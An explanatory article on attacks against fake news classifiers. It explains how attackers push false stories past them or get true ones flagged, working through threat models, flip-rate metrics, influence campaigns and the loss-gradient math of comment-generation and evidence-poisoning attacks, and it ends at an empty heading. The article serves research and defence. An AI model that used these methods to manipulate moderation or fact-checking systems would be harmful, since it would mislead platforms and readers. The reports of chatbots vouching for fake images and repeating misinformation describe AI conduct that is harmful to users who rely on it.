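# Two opposite attacks on fake news classifiers: passing false stories as real and getting real stories flagged as fake

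## What a fake news classifier decides and the two ways it can be wrong

Fake news is false or misleading material that circulates as news, and a fake news classifier is a computer model that tries to detect it. The model gives a story a score for being fake, then uses the score to label it real or fake. Large platforms use such models to moderate what people post, sometimes to filter posts before people judge them and sometimes without human judgement, as Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion noted in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023).

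A model that labels news stories as real or fake can make two errors. It can pass a false story as real, or it can flag a true story as fake. Both errors happen even without an attacker, because no model learns the difference perfectly. But an attacker can also cause either one on purpose by changing part of the model's input. Someone spreading a hoax wants it to pass as real, while someone embarrassed by an accurate report may want it flagged as fake.

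### What goes in

The simplest classifiers take only the text of an article. They can't check its claims against the outside world, so they rely on style, and wording that was common in the unreliable articles in their training data counts against a story. The labels on the training articles can be rough. For one task in BODEGA, a set of robustness tests that Przybyła and colleagues built, the labels on 60,235 articles depend on the political bias of the outlet, and nobody checked the articles one by one.

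Other classifiers also use a story's social context, meaning the comments under it and the record of who shared it. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) describes comments as a strong signal, and several leading classifiers of that time combined them with the article text. Some systems compare a claim with evidence, such as encyclopedia passages, and output whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The newest systems do much of this work with large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, which can search the web and call other tools before giving a verdict. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into four layers (content, social context, evidence and the verification workflow) and describes attacks on each.

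Attackers differ in which of these inputs they can change. Le and colleagues point out that only the publisher can rewrite an article after publication, but anyone with an account can comment on it. A hoaxer usually controls the text of the hoax. Someone who wants a newspaper's true story flagged usually can't change the text, so they have to manipulate the comments, the sharing or the evidence.

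### From score to label to consequence

In research on these attacks, the label 1 usually means fake and 0 means real. The classifier gives each story a score from 0 to 1 and labels it 1 if the score is at or above a threshold, typically 0.5. A lower threshold catches more fake stories but also flags more true ones. Choosing a threshold when there are attackers is a separate question. A story's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold, which is how far an attacker has to move the score to change the label.

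In an example from Przybyła and colleagues, a propaganda classifier gave a sentence that contained propaganda a score of 0.948, about 0.45 above the threshold of 0.5. An attacking program tried 26 rewordings and chose one that changed a single word. This lowered the score to about 0.453 and changed the label. The model now scored the wrong answer only slightly higher than the right one, but the label alone doesn't show how close the scores were.

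What happens next depends on the platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, summarizes its policy as "remove, reduce, inform" in *Our approach to misinformation*. It removes misinformation only in limited cases, such as when it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interference with voting. Otherwise, in countries where Meta works with outside fact-checkers, it may rank a story lower after they rate it false, and it attaches a notice to the post. Before that, Meta's classifier sends the fact-checkers posts it predicts to be misinformation. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, these posts may appear lower in the feed until they are reviewed. A true story that is wrongly flagged can therefore lose readers before anyone has checked it. If a hoax gets a low score, the classifier doesn't send it to the fact-checkers, so someone has to notice it another way.

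This arrangement is shrinking. In the United States, Meta has replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which are user-written corrections that appear only if contributors who normally disagree with each other find them helpful. In September 2026 the company began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, and its oversight board asked it not to replace fact-checking with the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

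The European Union's Digital Services Act defines content moderation broadly. The definition, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers demotion, demonetisation, disabled access, removal and the suspension of accounts, "whether automated or not". Demotion here means that the platform ranks a post lower. This differs from a demotion attack, in which an outsider tries to get a true story labelled fake.

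### The four outcomes

Take ten invented stories, four of them fake and six real. The share of fake stories, here 40%, is the base rate. Before any attack, the classifier sorts them like this:

| | Label 1 (fake) | Label 0 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake story** | 3 correct | 1 false negative (missed fake) |
| **Real story** | 1 false positive (wrong flag) | 5 correct |

"Positive" means the classifier labeled a story fake, and "negative" means it labeled the story real. A false negative is therefore a fake story labeled real, and a false positive is a real story labeled fake. This classifier is right eight times out of ten, but that figure doesn't show that it misses a quarter of the fake stories and flags a sixth of the real ones.

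### Promotion and demotion attacks

A promotion attack makes the classifier label a fake story real, and a demotion attack makes it label a real story fake. The label the attacker wants is the target label, L*, which is 0 (real) in a promotion attack and 1 (fake) in a demotion attack. Many experiments instead use an untargeted attack, in which any changed label counts as a success.

In BODEGA, a targeted attack starts only from non-credible texts that the classifier labelled correctly, so it is always a promotion attack. BODEGA has no targeted test for demotion attacks. In older security research, by contrast, a targeted attack is aimed at a particular message, whichever kind of error it causes.

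The distinction comes from that older research. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, and described two goals an attacker might have. The attacker might want to get an advertisement in front of the victim, or to stop a legitimate message from arriving, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. These goals match a general classification of attacks that members of the same group first published in 2006 and that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) extended in *The security of machine learning*. In that classification, an integrity attack gets hostile input past a filter as a false negative, while an availability attack causes false positives, so that the filter blocks good input. When the target is a fake news classifier, a promotion attack is an integrity attack and a demotion attack is an availability attack.

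The error an attacker causes may not reveal the attacker's aim, though. Nelson and colleagues noted that a spammer could make a spam filter block so much good mail that the victim turned it off, letting all the spam through. Similarly, someone with hoaxes to spread might first get true stories flagged as fake, hoping that a platform would stop trusting its classifier.

Barreno and colleagues also wrote that attacks were "not common" in which the learned component of an already trained filter was made to block good input, and they suspected that there were easier ways to deny service. A spammer usually can't add text to someone else's email, but anyone can comment on someone else's article on social media, and some classifiers take those comments as input. Le and colleagues use such comments in their attack and state both goals. The comments keep a fake article from being detected and removed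 when L* = 0, and get a real article treated as fake when L* = 1.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a finished model, such as the wording of a story or the comments below it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants material in the training data so that the model later makes errors on stories that nobody has altered. These are the usual terms today, and both appear in the OECD's summary of a taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

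Either kind of attack can serve either target label. The SpamBayes experiments used poisoning for demotion. The attack emails were correctly labeled as spam, but they were full of words that occur in ordinary mail, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter became useless to most people. A defender might well notice the attack, however, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail combined. A narrower version targeted a single expected email and kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time when the attacker knew its contents well. Filters have changed a great deal since 2008, but poisoning is still possible in principle. Wei and colleagues cite work in which fabricated posts contaminate the data that platforms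 and their detection systems depend on.

Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to a story would move its score most, while a black-box attacker cannot see those parameters. Przybyła and colleagues still let a black-box attacker submit texts and observe the output, but Le and colleagues do not. Their attacker instead trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the hidden classifier, and relies on attacks that work on the surrogate to work on the original too. Le and colleagues let the two models share the same training data because reliably labelled fake news is scarce and mostly public. That assumption is reasonable for academic classifiers but more doubtful for a platform with years of private moderation records.

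BODEGA uses grey-box access, which falls in between. The attacker does not have the model's parameters but knows its general design and training data, and gets both a label and a score for any text submitted. The score helps because it shows whether a change moved the story closer to the threshold even when the label stayed the same. Przybyła and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than either extreme, since platforms seldom publish their models but tend to build on the same few well-known designs. They also allow unlimited attempts, which many services would not. A success rate from such a test is therefore a better guide to what a patient, well-informed attacker could do than to how often attacks would succeed on an actual platform.

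### Counting the two directions separately

The flip rate is the share of correctly labelled stories whose label an attack reverses. Tong, Gong and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *CogniDir*, define one for each direction. Write N(y, a, b) for the number of stories with true label y, label a before the attack and label b under attack. Then:

promotion flip rate = N(1, 1, 0) / [N(1, 1, 0) + N(1, 1, 1)]

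demotion flip rate = N(0, 0, 1) / [N(0, 0, 1) + N(0, 0, 0)]

Each denominator holds only stories that the classifier had right to begin with, because an attacker gets no credit for an error that was already there. Here are the ten invented stories again, with a threshold of 0.5 and an attacker who tries to push every correctly labelled story across it:

| Story | Truth | Score before | Score under attack | Result |
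|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake | 0.95 | 0.70 | holds |
| 2 | fake | 0.75 | 0.40 | flips to real |
| 3 | fake | 0.60 | 0.30 | flips to real |
| 4 | fake | 0.35 | – | already missed |
| 5 | real | 0.05 | 0.15 | holds |
| 6 | real | 0.10 | 0.25 | holds |
| 7 | real | 0.15 | 0.30 | holds |
| 8 | real | 0.25 | 0.45 | holds |
| 9 | real | 0.40 | 0.65 | flips to fake |
| 10 | real | 0.55 | – | already flagged |

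Two of the three correctly labelled fake stories flip to real, a promotion flip rate of 67%. One of the five correctly labelled real stories flips to fake, a demotion flip rate of 20%. Pooling the two directions gives three flips out of eight, or 37.5%.

Suppose a different classifier starts from the same labels, but the attack flips the labels of none of the fake stories and three of the real ones. Its flip rates are 0% for promotion and 60% for demotion, and the pooled rate is again 37.5%. A platform worried about hoaxes should prefer this second classifier, and a newspaper worried about false flags should prefer the first, but neither could tell this from the pooled rate. Pooling also gives more weight to the class with more correctly labelled stories, which in most test collections is real news.

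Published results show the same effect in a milder form. Tong and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on GenFEND, a classifier from 2024 that uses comments, by adding misleading comments that language models had written. They then split the results by direction:

| Test collection | Fake stories / real stories | Promotion flip rate | Demotion flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 70 / 112 | 47.9% | 36.4% |
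| Weibo20 | 119 / 177 | 31.6% | 39.0% |
| RumourEval-19 | 16 / 39 | 50.0% | 54.5% |

On Weibo16, a collection of Chinese social media posts, promotion was the easier attack by more than eleven points. On Weibo20, from the same platform, demotion was easier by more than seven. Pooling the two directions in proportion to the number of fake and real stories gives roughly 41% for Weibo16 and 36% for Weibo20, which hides the reversal. Tong and colleagues conclude that the weakness is general rather than specific to one target label. Their figures support that for this classifier, since at least three in ten labels flipped in every cell, but they do not establish which direction is easier. The 4.5-point gap on RumourEval-19 means very little, because the count includes at most 16 fake stories, and one more or one fewer flipping would shift the promotion rate by over six points.

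## Why an attacker would promote fake news or discredit real news

A hoaxer may want a false story to pass as real, and someone hurt by a true story may want it flagged as fake, but either may get what they want without attacking a classifier. They can deceive readers directly or abuse the tools that let users report posts. Most documented cases are of these two kinds, whereas the attacks on fake news classifiers described so far come from experiments.

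### What a promoter gains and risks

Some attackers promote fake news to make money. A website that sells advertising earns more when more people open its pages, and an invented story usually costs less to produce than a reported one. The owner may not care whether readers believe the story as long as they click on it. If a platform's classifier flags the story as fake, the platform may rank it lower in people's feeds, and the site then loses visitors and advertising income. The owner can avoid this by getting the classifier to label the story real.

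Attackers can also profit from a large audience without advertising. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that posted AI-generated engagement bait (material designed to draw reactions) to find victims for gift-card fraud.

Political promoters often pay for reach instead of earning from it. Meta gave approximate figures for the followers and advertising spending of several covert networks that it removed, mostly in the first half of 2026:

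| Origin of network | Main audience | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | – | $27,600 |
| Russia | Hungary | 15,200 | – | $1,400 |
| Russia | mainly France | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Israel | eight countries | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |

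The first network in the table spent about 11 cents per follower, and the Russian one aimed mainly at France spent about $16. Followers are a poor measure of influence because some may be fake accounts and nobody knows how many of the others believed what they read. Still, it seems that spending money isn't enough to gain an audience. The Israeli network spent almost nothing on ads and instead ran automated accounts that posted AI-written comments under its own posts, which made the posts look popular and helped them spread.

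Meta thinks this network was a business working for several clients, so the person who benefits from a false story may neither write nor spread it. Le and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that someone might hire an attacker to promote fake news or demote real news. Meta's findings support the claim that people hire others to promote fake news, but not that anyone hires people to attack a fake news classifier.

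A promoter who fails can lose accounts, Pages and the money spent building them up. Experienced operators plan for this. One Iranian network kept accounts in reserve. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, constantly sets up new imitation websites, so one failed story sets it back very little. Meta's systems usually block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them. The campaign stopped for more than a month early in 2026, then resumed with the same methods and a new target, Hungary.

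However, a network that gets a false story past a classifier may still be taken down. Meta removes these networks for deceptive behaviour, whatever they post, and it found them through signs such as links between accounts. Some of their material also wouldn't need to fool a classifier. One Russian campaign promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, and a perfect fake news classifier would label those articles real.

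### What an attacker gains by discrediting a true story

The simplest reason to attack a true story is that the story is damaging. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that tried to get activists and other critics of the government removed from Facebook. Its members used real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of false complaints against their targets, a tactic called mass reporting. If it works, it can silence a critic altogether, which is a much bigger gain than hiding one post. But the complaints alleged "various violations", so the case doesn't show that anyone reported true stories as false news.

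Attackers sometimes get real stories flagged as fake to hurt the publisher. In 2018 Tessa Lyons, the Facebook product manager responsible for fighting misinformation, said some users reported stories as false because "they're intentionally trying to target a particular publisher", according to the South China Morning Post. One wrong flag mainly hurts the flagged article, but a series could make readers doubt everything the outlet publishes. A rival of the outlet or a government it is investigating could benefit from that doubt even if each flag were removed within days.

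A third benefit comes from doubt about news in general. As people learn how convincing fakes have become, it gets easier for a liar to dismiss real evidence, such as a recording, by showing only that it might be fake. According to the Brennan Center, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend.

Promoting a fake can also make people doubt real evidence. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran that a commentator posted in April 2026, claiming it showed the killing of protesters in January. Fact-checkers exposed the image, but the killings were real, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the exposed fake helped the Iranian government cast doubt on genuine evidence of them. If so, a classifier that correctly labelled the image fake would not have prevented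 this harm and might have added to it.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a true story fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) had said something insensitive or embarrassing.

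In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined these ratings into one measure of support.

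When participants had read about the scandal in text, the version of the lie about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments, and the version about opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers in this field would call these effects small to medium. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party, who were the most likely to reject the lie, became more favourable on average.

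The results were different for video. When participants had watched the politician make the remark, only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain. This suggests that recordings are harder to discredit, but the finding may be out of date. The last experiments took place in November 2022, before AI video tools were in wide use, and a politician who calls a real video fake may be more believable now.

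Why the lie worked is less clear. Three of the experiments found no significant drop in belief in the scandal. In the fifth, which asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to 36% with one version of the lie and 35% with the other. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some people may like a politician who stands up to the media.

The lies also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. This counts against the idea that each false accusation makes people trust journalism less, although trust was low to begin with and each participant saw only one or two scandals. In the remaining experiment, the lie won more support than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, and left trust in the media 0.12 lower, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. A plain denial did not do significantly worse than a claim of misinformation,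 so calling a story fake news may add little to simply denying it.

None of the politicians' statements cited a classifier. A label from an apparently neutral system could make such a lie more convincing, but these experiments didn't measure by how much. Another experiment found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain. If that is right, a successful demotion attack could help the liar both by supporting the lie and by hindering the correction.

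### Control of the story and timing

A promoter who wrote the false story can revise it before publishing and choose when to release it. The Russian network aimed at Hungary set up some Pages months in advance and posted legitimate news on them, then renamed them all at once just before the campaign.

Someone attacking a newspaper's report has no such freedom and usually has to wait until it is published. The attacker can then use false user reports or planted sources, as well as comments and shares. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who plants false evidence where an automated fact-checker will look for it, to make the system reject a true claim or endorse a false one.

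One partial exception is that an attacker can alter a copy of a true picture. In April 2024 unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator found the original, but Alimardani and Rigot report that the altered version kept circulating.

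An outside attacker has less to lose than a promoter who has built up a website and an audience. If false reports against a real story fail, the story stays as it was and the attacker loses at most some accounts. An attack on breaking news has to happen quickly, though. Suppose a story would normally reach 70,000 people on its first day and 10,000 on its third. If a wrong flag halved its reach for the first day, the story would lose 35,000 readers, even if a reviewer removed the flag the next morning. It would lose only 5,000 if the same flag came on the third day.

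A hoax can influence people within a day, especially just before an election, but one that earns advertising money is worth more the longer it stays up. If a platform catches it, its author can publish a new version. A newspaper can't make a delayed report timely again, so an attacker has a reason to get a real story flagged even if a reviewer later removes the flag. The platform may already be showing the story to fewer people before that review.

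Alimardani and Rigot make a similar argument about evidence from wars. They write that a false accusation only has to create "an interval of doubt". In one of their cases, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of graves dug for children killed in a strike on a school in Minab. Some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks showed that the photograph was real, but by then the accusation had spread. The article doesn't measure how many people believed the accusation or changed their minds afterwards, so it is better evidence of how the tactic works than of how effective it is.

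### False experts and mistaken AI tools

An attacker can discredit a true report by posing as a fact-checker. The Russian site War on Fakes has presented itself as a fact-checker since 2022 while calling accurate reports about the war in Ukraine fake. Its readers see what looks like a correction, and the attacker doesn't need to make a classifier err.

An attacker can also promote a claim by inventing experts to support it. The Russian network that spent $6,400 and gained about 400 followers invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with its own index of countries' independence. It also placed fabricated research papers on real academic hosting sites. Meta said the aim was to make the network's claims look like legitimate scholarship. Such papers could in principle mislead an automated fact-checker that searches the web, but Meta doesn't report that they did.

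More recently, people have used results from AI detection tools as evidence. In 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Some users ran it through Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and cited this as proof that he was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, confirmed that the video was genuine. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background, which seems to have misled the tool.

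To see how common such errors are, Blachez and colleagues gave 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war to five detection tools. The tools wrongly called a photograph AI-generated in 10 of the 75 tests, or about 13%. ScamAI made six of the errors, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made none. But Sightengine missed 10 of 15 pictures that the researchers had heavily altered with AI, whereas AI or Not caught all 15. The test used too few pictures to rank the tools reliably, but it shows that someone who wants to dismiss a real photograph can try several tools and cite any that calls it AI-generated.

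With some tools, an attacker needs little effort to discredit real text. eNCA's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam* reports that AFP's fact-checkers tested three AI text detectors that wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated, then offered to "humanize" it for a fee. The detectors flagged even nonsense, and two seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggests their results may have been scripted. Pro-government influencers in Hungary shared screenshots from one of these tools to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

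A detection tool can also give a wrong verdict when no one has attacked it. In September 2026, some tools rated a genuine AFP photograph as likely fabricated, according to Annie Lab (2026). The photograph showed a large display welcoming China's president, Xi Jinping, with the wrong Arabic name for China. The display really did contain that mistake, but it could easily have made the photograph look suspicious.

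AI tools also make the opposite error of accepting fake content as real. The Star's *AI's blind spot* (2025) reports that Google's AI mode told users a fake picture of the Philippine politician Zaldy Co was authentic, although Google's own AI had generated it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the chatbot Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph from a White House dinner, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated misinformation about false claims even after it had published articles on them.

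As far as anyone knows, the tools in these cases made mistakes without being manipulated, and people sometimes then used the mistakes to persuade others. Detection tools also have a narrower purpose than fake news classifiers, since they estimate only whether AI made or changed something. A story can be false even if its photograph is genuine, or true even if the photograph was retouched.

### Abuse of reporting tools

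False reports come closer to an attack on an automated system. By 2018 Facebook had given users more ways to report problems, and some users were reporting true stories as false. The company responded by giving users a score between zero and one that predicted how trustworthy they were (Morris, 2018, *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are*). Lyons said the score was neither an absolute measure of a person's credibility nor a single score for everything a user did.

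The score drew on how accurate a person's earlier reports had been. If someone had reported an article as false and a fact-checker had agreed, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight. It might give less weight to someone who reported many articles whether or not they were true. According to Boing Boing, Facebook's algorithms used the score, along with many other signals, to help decide which stories to review. False reports could therefore influence how an automated system handled a true story, though they would most likely have led to a review rather than a fake label.

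Not all of these reports were attacks. Lyons said that people often reported stories because they disagreed with them, and a platform can't easily tell from a single report whether the reader disagreed with the story or was attacking it. Coordination is better evidence of intent. In July 2021, before it acted against the Vietnamese network that targeted activists, Facebook removed another Vietnamese group, "E47", which had organised its members to report posts they disliked, according to BusinessWorld.

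### Attacks on the classifier itself

When an attacker posts comments in bulk, it can be difficult to tell whether the target is people or a classifier. In 2021 Meta removed a network linked to an anti-vaccination movement in Italy and France. Its members had flooded posts by news organisations and individuals with comments, and Gleicher described their aim as intimidation. The experiments by Le and colleagues also put comments under news posts, but a program wrote each one to change a classifier's score. The comments from Italy and France might have had the same effect if a classifier was using comments as input, but there is no sign that anyone planned this.

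There is better evidence that promoters try to get around automated moderation in general. Meta reports that sophisticated operators use fake accounts to avoid its detection systems, and that the French and Spanish network ran patriotic ads without overt politics to get around its rules on political advertising. Since these operators adapt to a platform's defences, it is reasonable to expect that they would also reword a false story that a classifier kept catching, but Meta's report doesn't describe anyone doing so.

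The case for expecting demotion attacks on a classifier rests on motive. Mass reporting shows that people will abuse a platform's systems to silence critics, and the screenshots from detection tools show that a machine's verdict can help discredit true material. He and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries to sway voters by targeting a candidate's claims in a presidential debate, but they assume this motive and do not document a case. A successful attack could be hard to notice, because a comment written to change a score may look like any other comment. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

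## How the target label changes the attacker's optimisation

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier, or a surrogate model for it, can treat an attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss, a number that shrinks as the classifier's output gets closer to the target label, and searches for changes to the input that reduce it. Promotion and demotion can use the same loss with only the target label changed. Most of the differences between the two attacks are in the stories the attacker starts from and the edits that are possible.

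### The attack loss and its gradient

Le and colleagues train a program called a generator, which reads an article and writes comments to post under it. Let f be the surrogate's score for the article once those comments are there. The attack loss for one article is the cross-entropy between f and the target label:

loss = −[L* log f + (1 − L*) log(1 − f)]

Cross-entropy is near zero when the classifier's score is near the label, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label. Le and colleagues train the surrogate classifier with the same formula, using the true label in place of the attacker's target label, L*. Training changes the classifier's parameters to fit the true labels, whereas the attack keeps those parameters fixed and changes the generator's until its comments make the classifier output L*.

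Since L* is either 0 or 1, one of the two loss terms is always zero. In a promotion attack the loss is −log(1 − f), using the natural logarithm, which is 3.00 for a fake story that scores 0.95. In a demotion attack the loss is −log f, which is 2.30 for a real story that scores 0.10.

The direction of the attack is easiest to see in the logit, z, the number a classifier computes just before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1:

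f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so z = log[f / (1 − f)]

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, higher scores have positive logits and lower scores negative ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit takes two steps:

d(loss)/df = (f − L*) / [f(1 − f)]

df/dz = f(1 − f)

Multiplying them cancels the awkward part and leaves

d(loss)/dz = f − L*

The attacker reduces the loss by moving against its gradient. When L* = 0, the gradient is f, which is always positive, so the attacker lowers the logit. When L* = 1, the gradient is f − 1, which is always negative, so the attacker raises the logit. The fake story at 0.95 starts with a downward push of 0.95, and the real story at 0.10 starts with an upward push of 0.90. Each push weakens as the score approaches its target. The loss doesn't depend on the threshold, so the optimisation continues after the label flips. This helps an attacker who works on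 a surrogate, because the hidden classifier may score the story a little differently.

Comments are made of separate words, and nobody can shift a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. Le and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation to the choice of each word, which lets them trace the effect of the generator's parameters all the way to the surrogate's score. By the chain rule, the same factor multiplies everything further back:

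d(loss)/d(parameters) = (f − L*) × dz/d(parameters)

Switching L* from 0 to 1 reverses the attack's contribution to every update of the generator. Three other terms in its training reward comments that are fluent, resemble human writing and fit the article, and these don't depend on L*. The trained generator takes an article and random numbers as input, but no target label, so an attacker who wants to switch from promotion to demotion can reuse the code and data but has to retrain the generator. Le and colleagues did this, and demotion succeeded slightly less often than promotion in their white-box tests.

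### Targeted and untargeted attacks with two labels

Elsewhere in machine learning, an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has a harder task than one who will accept any wrong answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses face recognition to explain this. Someone who wants to pass as a specific authorised person must be recognised as that person, while someone who only wants to avoid recognition can accept any other identity.

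*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) argues that when a classifier has only two labels, lowering the probability of the current class is the same as raising the probability of the other. An untargeted attack on a correctly labelled story is therefore a promotion attack if the story is fake and a demotion attack if it is real.

The two versions can still run at different speeds. Suppose an untargeted attacker minimises log f, the log-probability of the correct label, for the fake story at f = 0.95. The gradient with respect to the logit is 1 − f, or 0.05, whereas the targeted loss gives a gradient of magnitude 0.95. Both attacks lower the logit, but the untargeted one starts with a gradient nineteen times smaller and may run out of steps. If a targeted attack beats an untargeted one on the same stories, the optimiser may be the reason.

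The equivalence also depends on the story having the correct label to begin with. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone while keeping the facts. They then recorded how the labels given by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, changed. One of their test sets, GossipCop, holds 792 real and 792 fake celebrity stories. Neutral rewriting changed 349 labels:

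| Truth | Label before | Label after | Stories | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake | fake | real | 128 | promotes a fake story |
| real | real | fake | 81 | demotes a real story |
| fake | real | fake | 62 | corrects a missed fake |
| real | fake | real | 78 | corrects a wrong flag |

Four in ten of these label changes corrected a classifier error. A test that counts any changed label as a success would count these corrections as successful attacks. Przybyła and colleagues note this problem in their own untargeted test, which includes stories the classifier had already mislabelled before the attack. *MANTIS* (2026) avoids it by counting only stories that the classifier first labelled correctly. However, its measure treats a story as vulnerable if any of three rewritings changes the label, and it combines the results for fake stories passed as real and real stories flagged as fake.

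With a third label, targeted and untargeted attacks would differ again. The fact-checking data in BODEGA originally included the verdict "not enough info", which Przybyła and colleagues removed to leave two classes. In a system that keeps this verdict, an untargeted attack on a true claim could succeed by making the evidence look insufficient, which damages the claim less than being labelled refuted.

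### What the goal changes outside the formula

A promotion attack starts from fake stories that the classifier caught, and a demotion attack from real stories that it passed. The promoter often has many stories to choose from. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, point out that someone setting up a false profile can use any invented face that passes as real. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, the forger needs ten uploads on average to get one through, without any optimisation. Someone who wants a specific newspaper report flagged has to work with that story, however far it is from the decision boundary.

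Eligibility also affects what a success rate means. Le and colleagues measure how often the classifier gives the target label, among articles it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Read literally, when L* = 0 this counts true articles as successes even though they were already labelled "real" before any change. The promotion flip rate excludes them.

The available edits also differ. A publisher can delete a sensational phrase from a hoax, while a commenter can only add text. The gradients for the two target labels point in exactly opposite directions, but a commenter generally can't reverse an attack that adds comments, because that would require removing other people's comments.

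The target label also determines what the attacker must preserve. A promoted fake has to keep its false claim, because if the rewording corrects the claim, "real" becomes the right label and the attacker gains nothing. Przybyła and colleagues therefore treat a rewording that changes an important name or number as a failed attack, even when the label flips. In a demotion attack, the true story has to stay true, because if the attacker inserts a falsehood into a copy of it, the classifier is right to flag that copy as fake.

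The cross-entropy loss falls just as far when the text has lost its meaning, so researchers have to add a constraint or check the results afterwards. Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 rewritten articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. Some of the real stories flagged as fake after negative rewriting may therefore no longer have been true. Attacks through comments avoid this problem because they leave the article unchanged.

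### Margins and the threshold

The fake story that scores 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, and the real one that scores 0.10 has a logit of −2.20. Logits measure distance better than scores here, because scores bunch up near 0 and 1. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 takes a change of 1.65 in the logit, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.54 takes only 0.16.

At a threshold of 0.5, whose logit is 0, a promoter has to move the fake story down by 2.94 and a demoter has to move the real story up by 2.20. The platform can change these distances by choosing another threshold:

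| Threshold | Logit of threshold | Distance for promotion | Distance for demotion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 4.33 | 0.81 | 5.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 3.58 | 5.14 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 makes it much harder to get the real story flagged, but roughly halves the distance the fake story has to move. If t is the threshold's logit, the two distances are t + 2.20 for the real story and 2.94 − t for the fake one. They add up to 5.14 wherever the threshold lies between the two stories' scores, so changing it makes one attack harder only by making the other easier. A threshold of about 0.59 would give each story a margin of 2.57. To protect against both attacks, a platform needs a classifier that scores the two stories further apart, or one whose scores change less when someone edits the input.

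A story further from the threshold can be easier to flip. Suppose each edit lowers the fake story's logit by 1 but raises the real story's by only 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the promoter then needs three edits and the demoter five, although the fake story starts further from the threshold. An attacker cares about how many edits are needed and how hard they are to make, which the margin only partly determines.

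### Which direction is easier, and why

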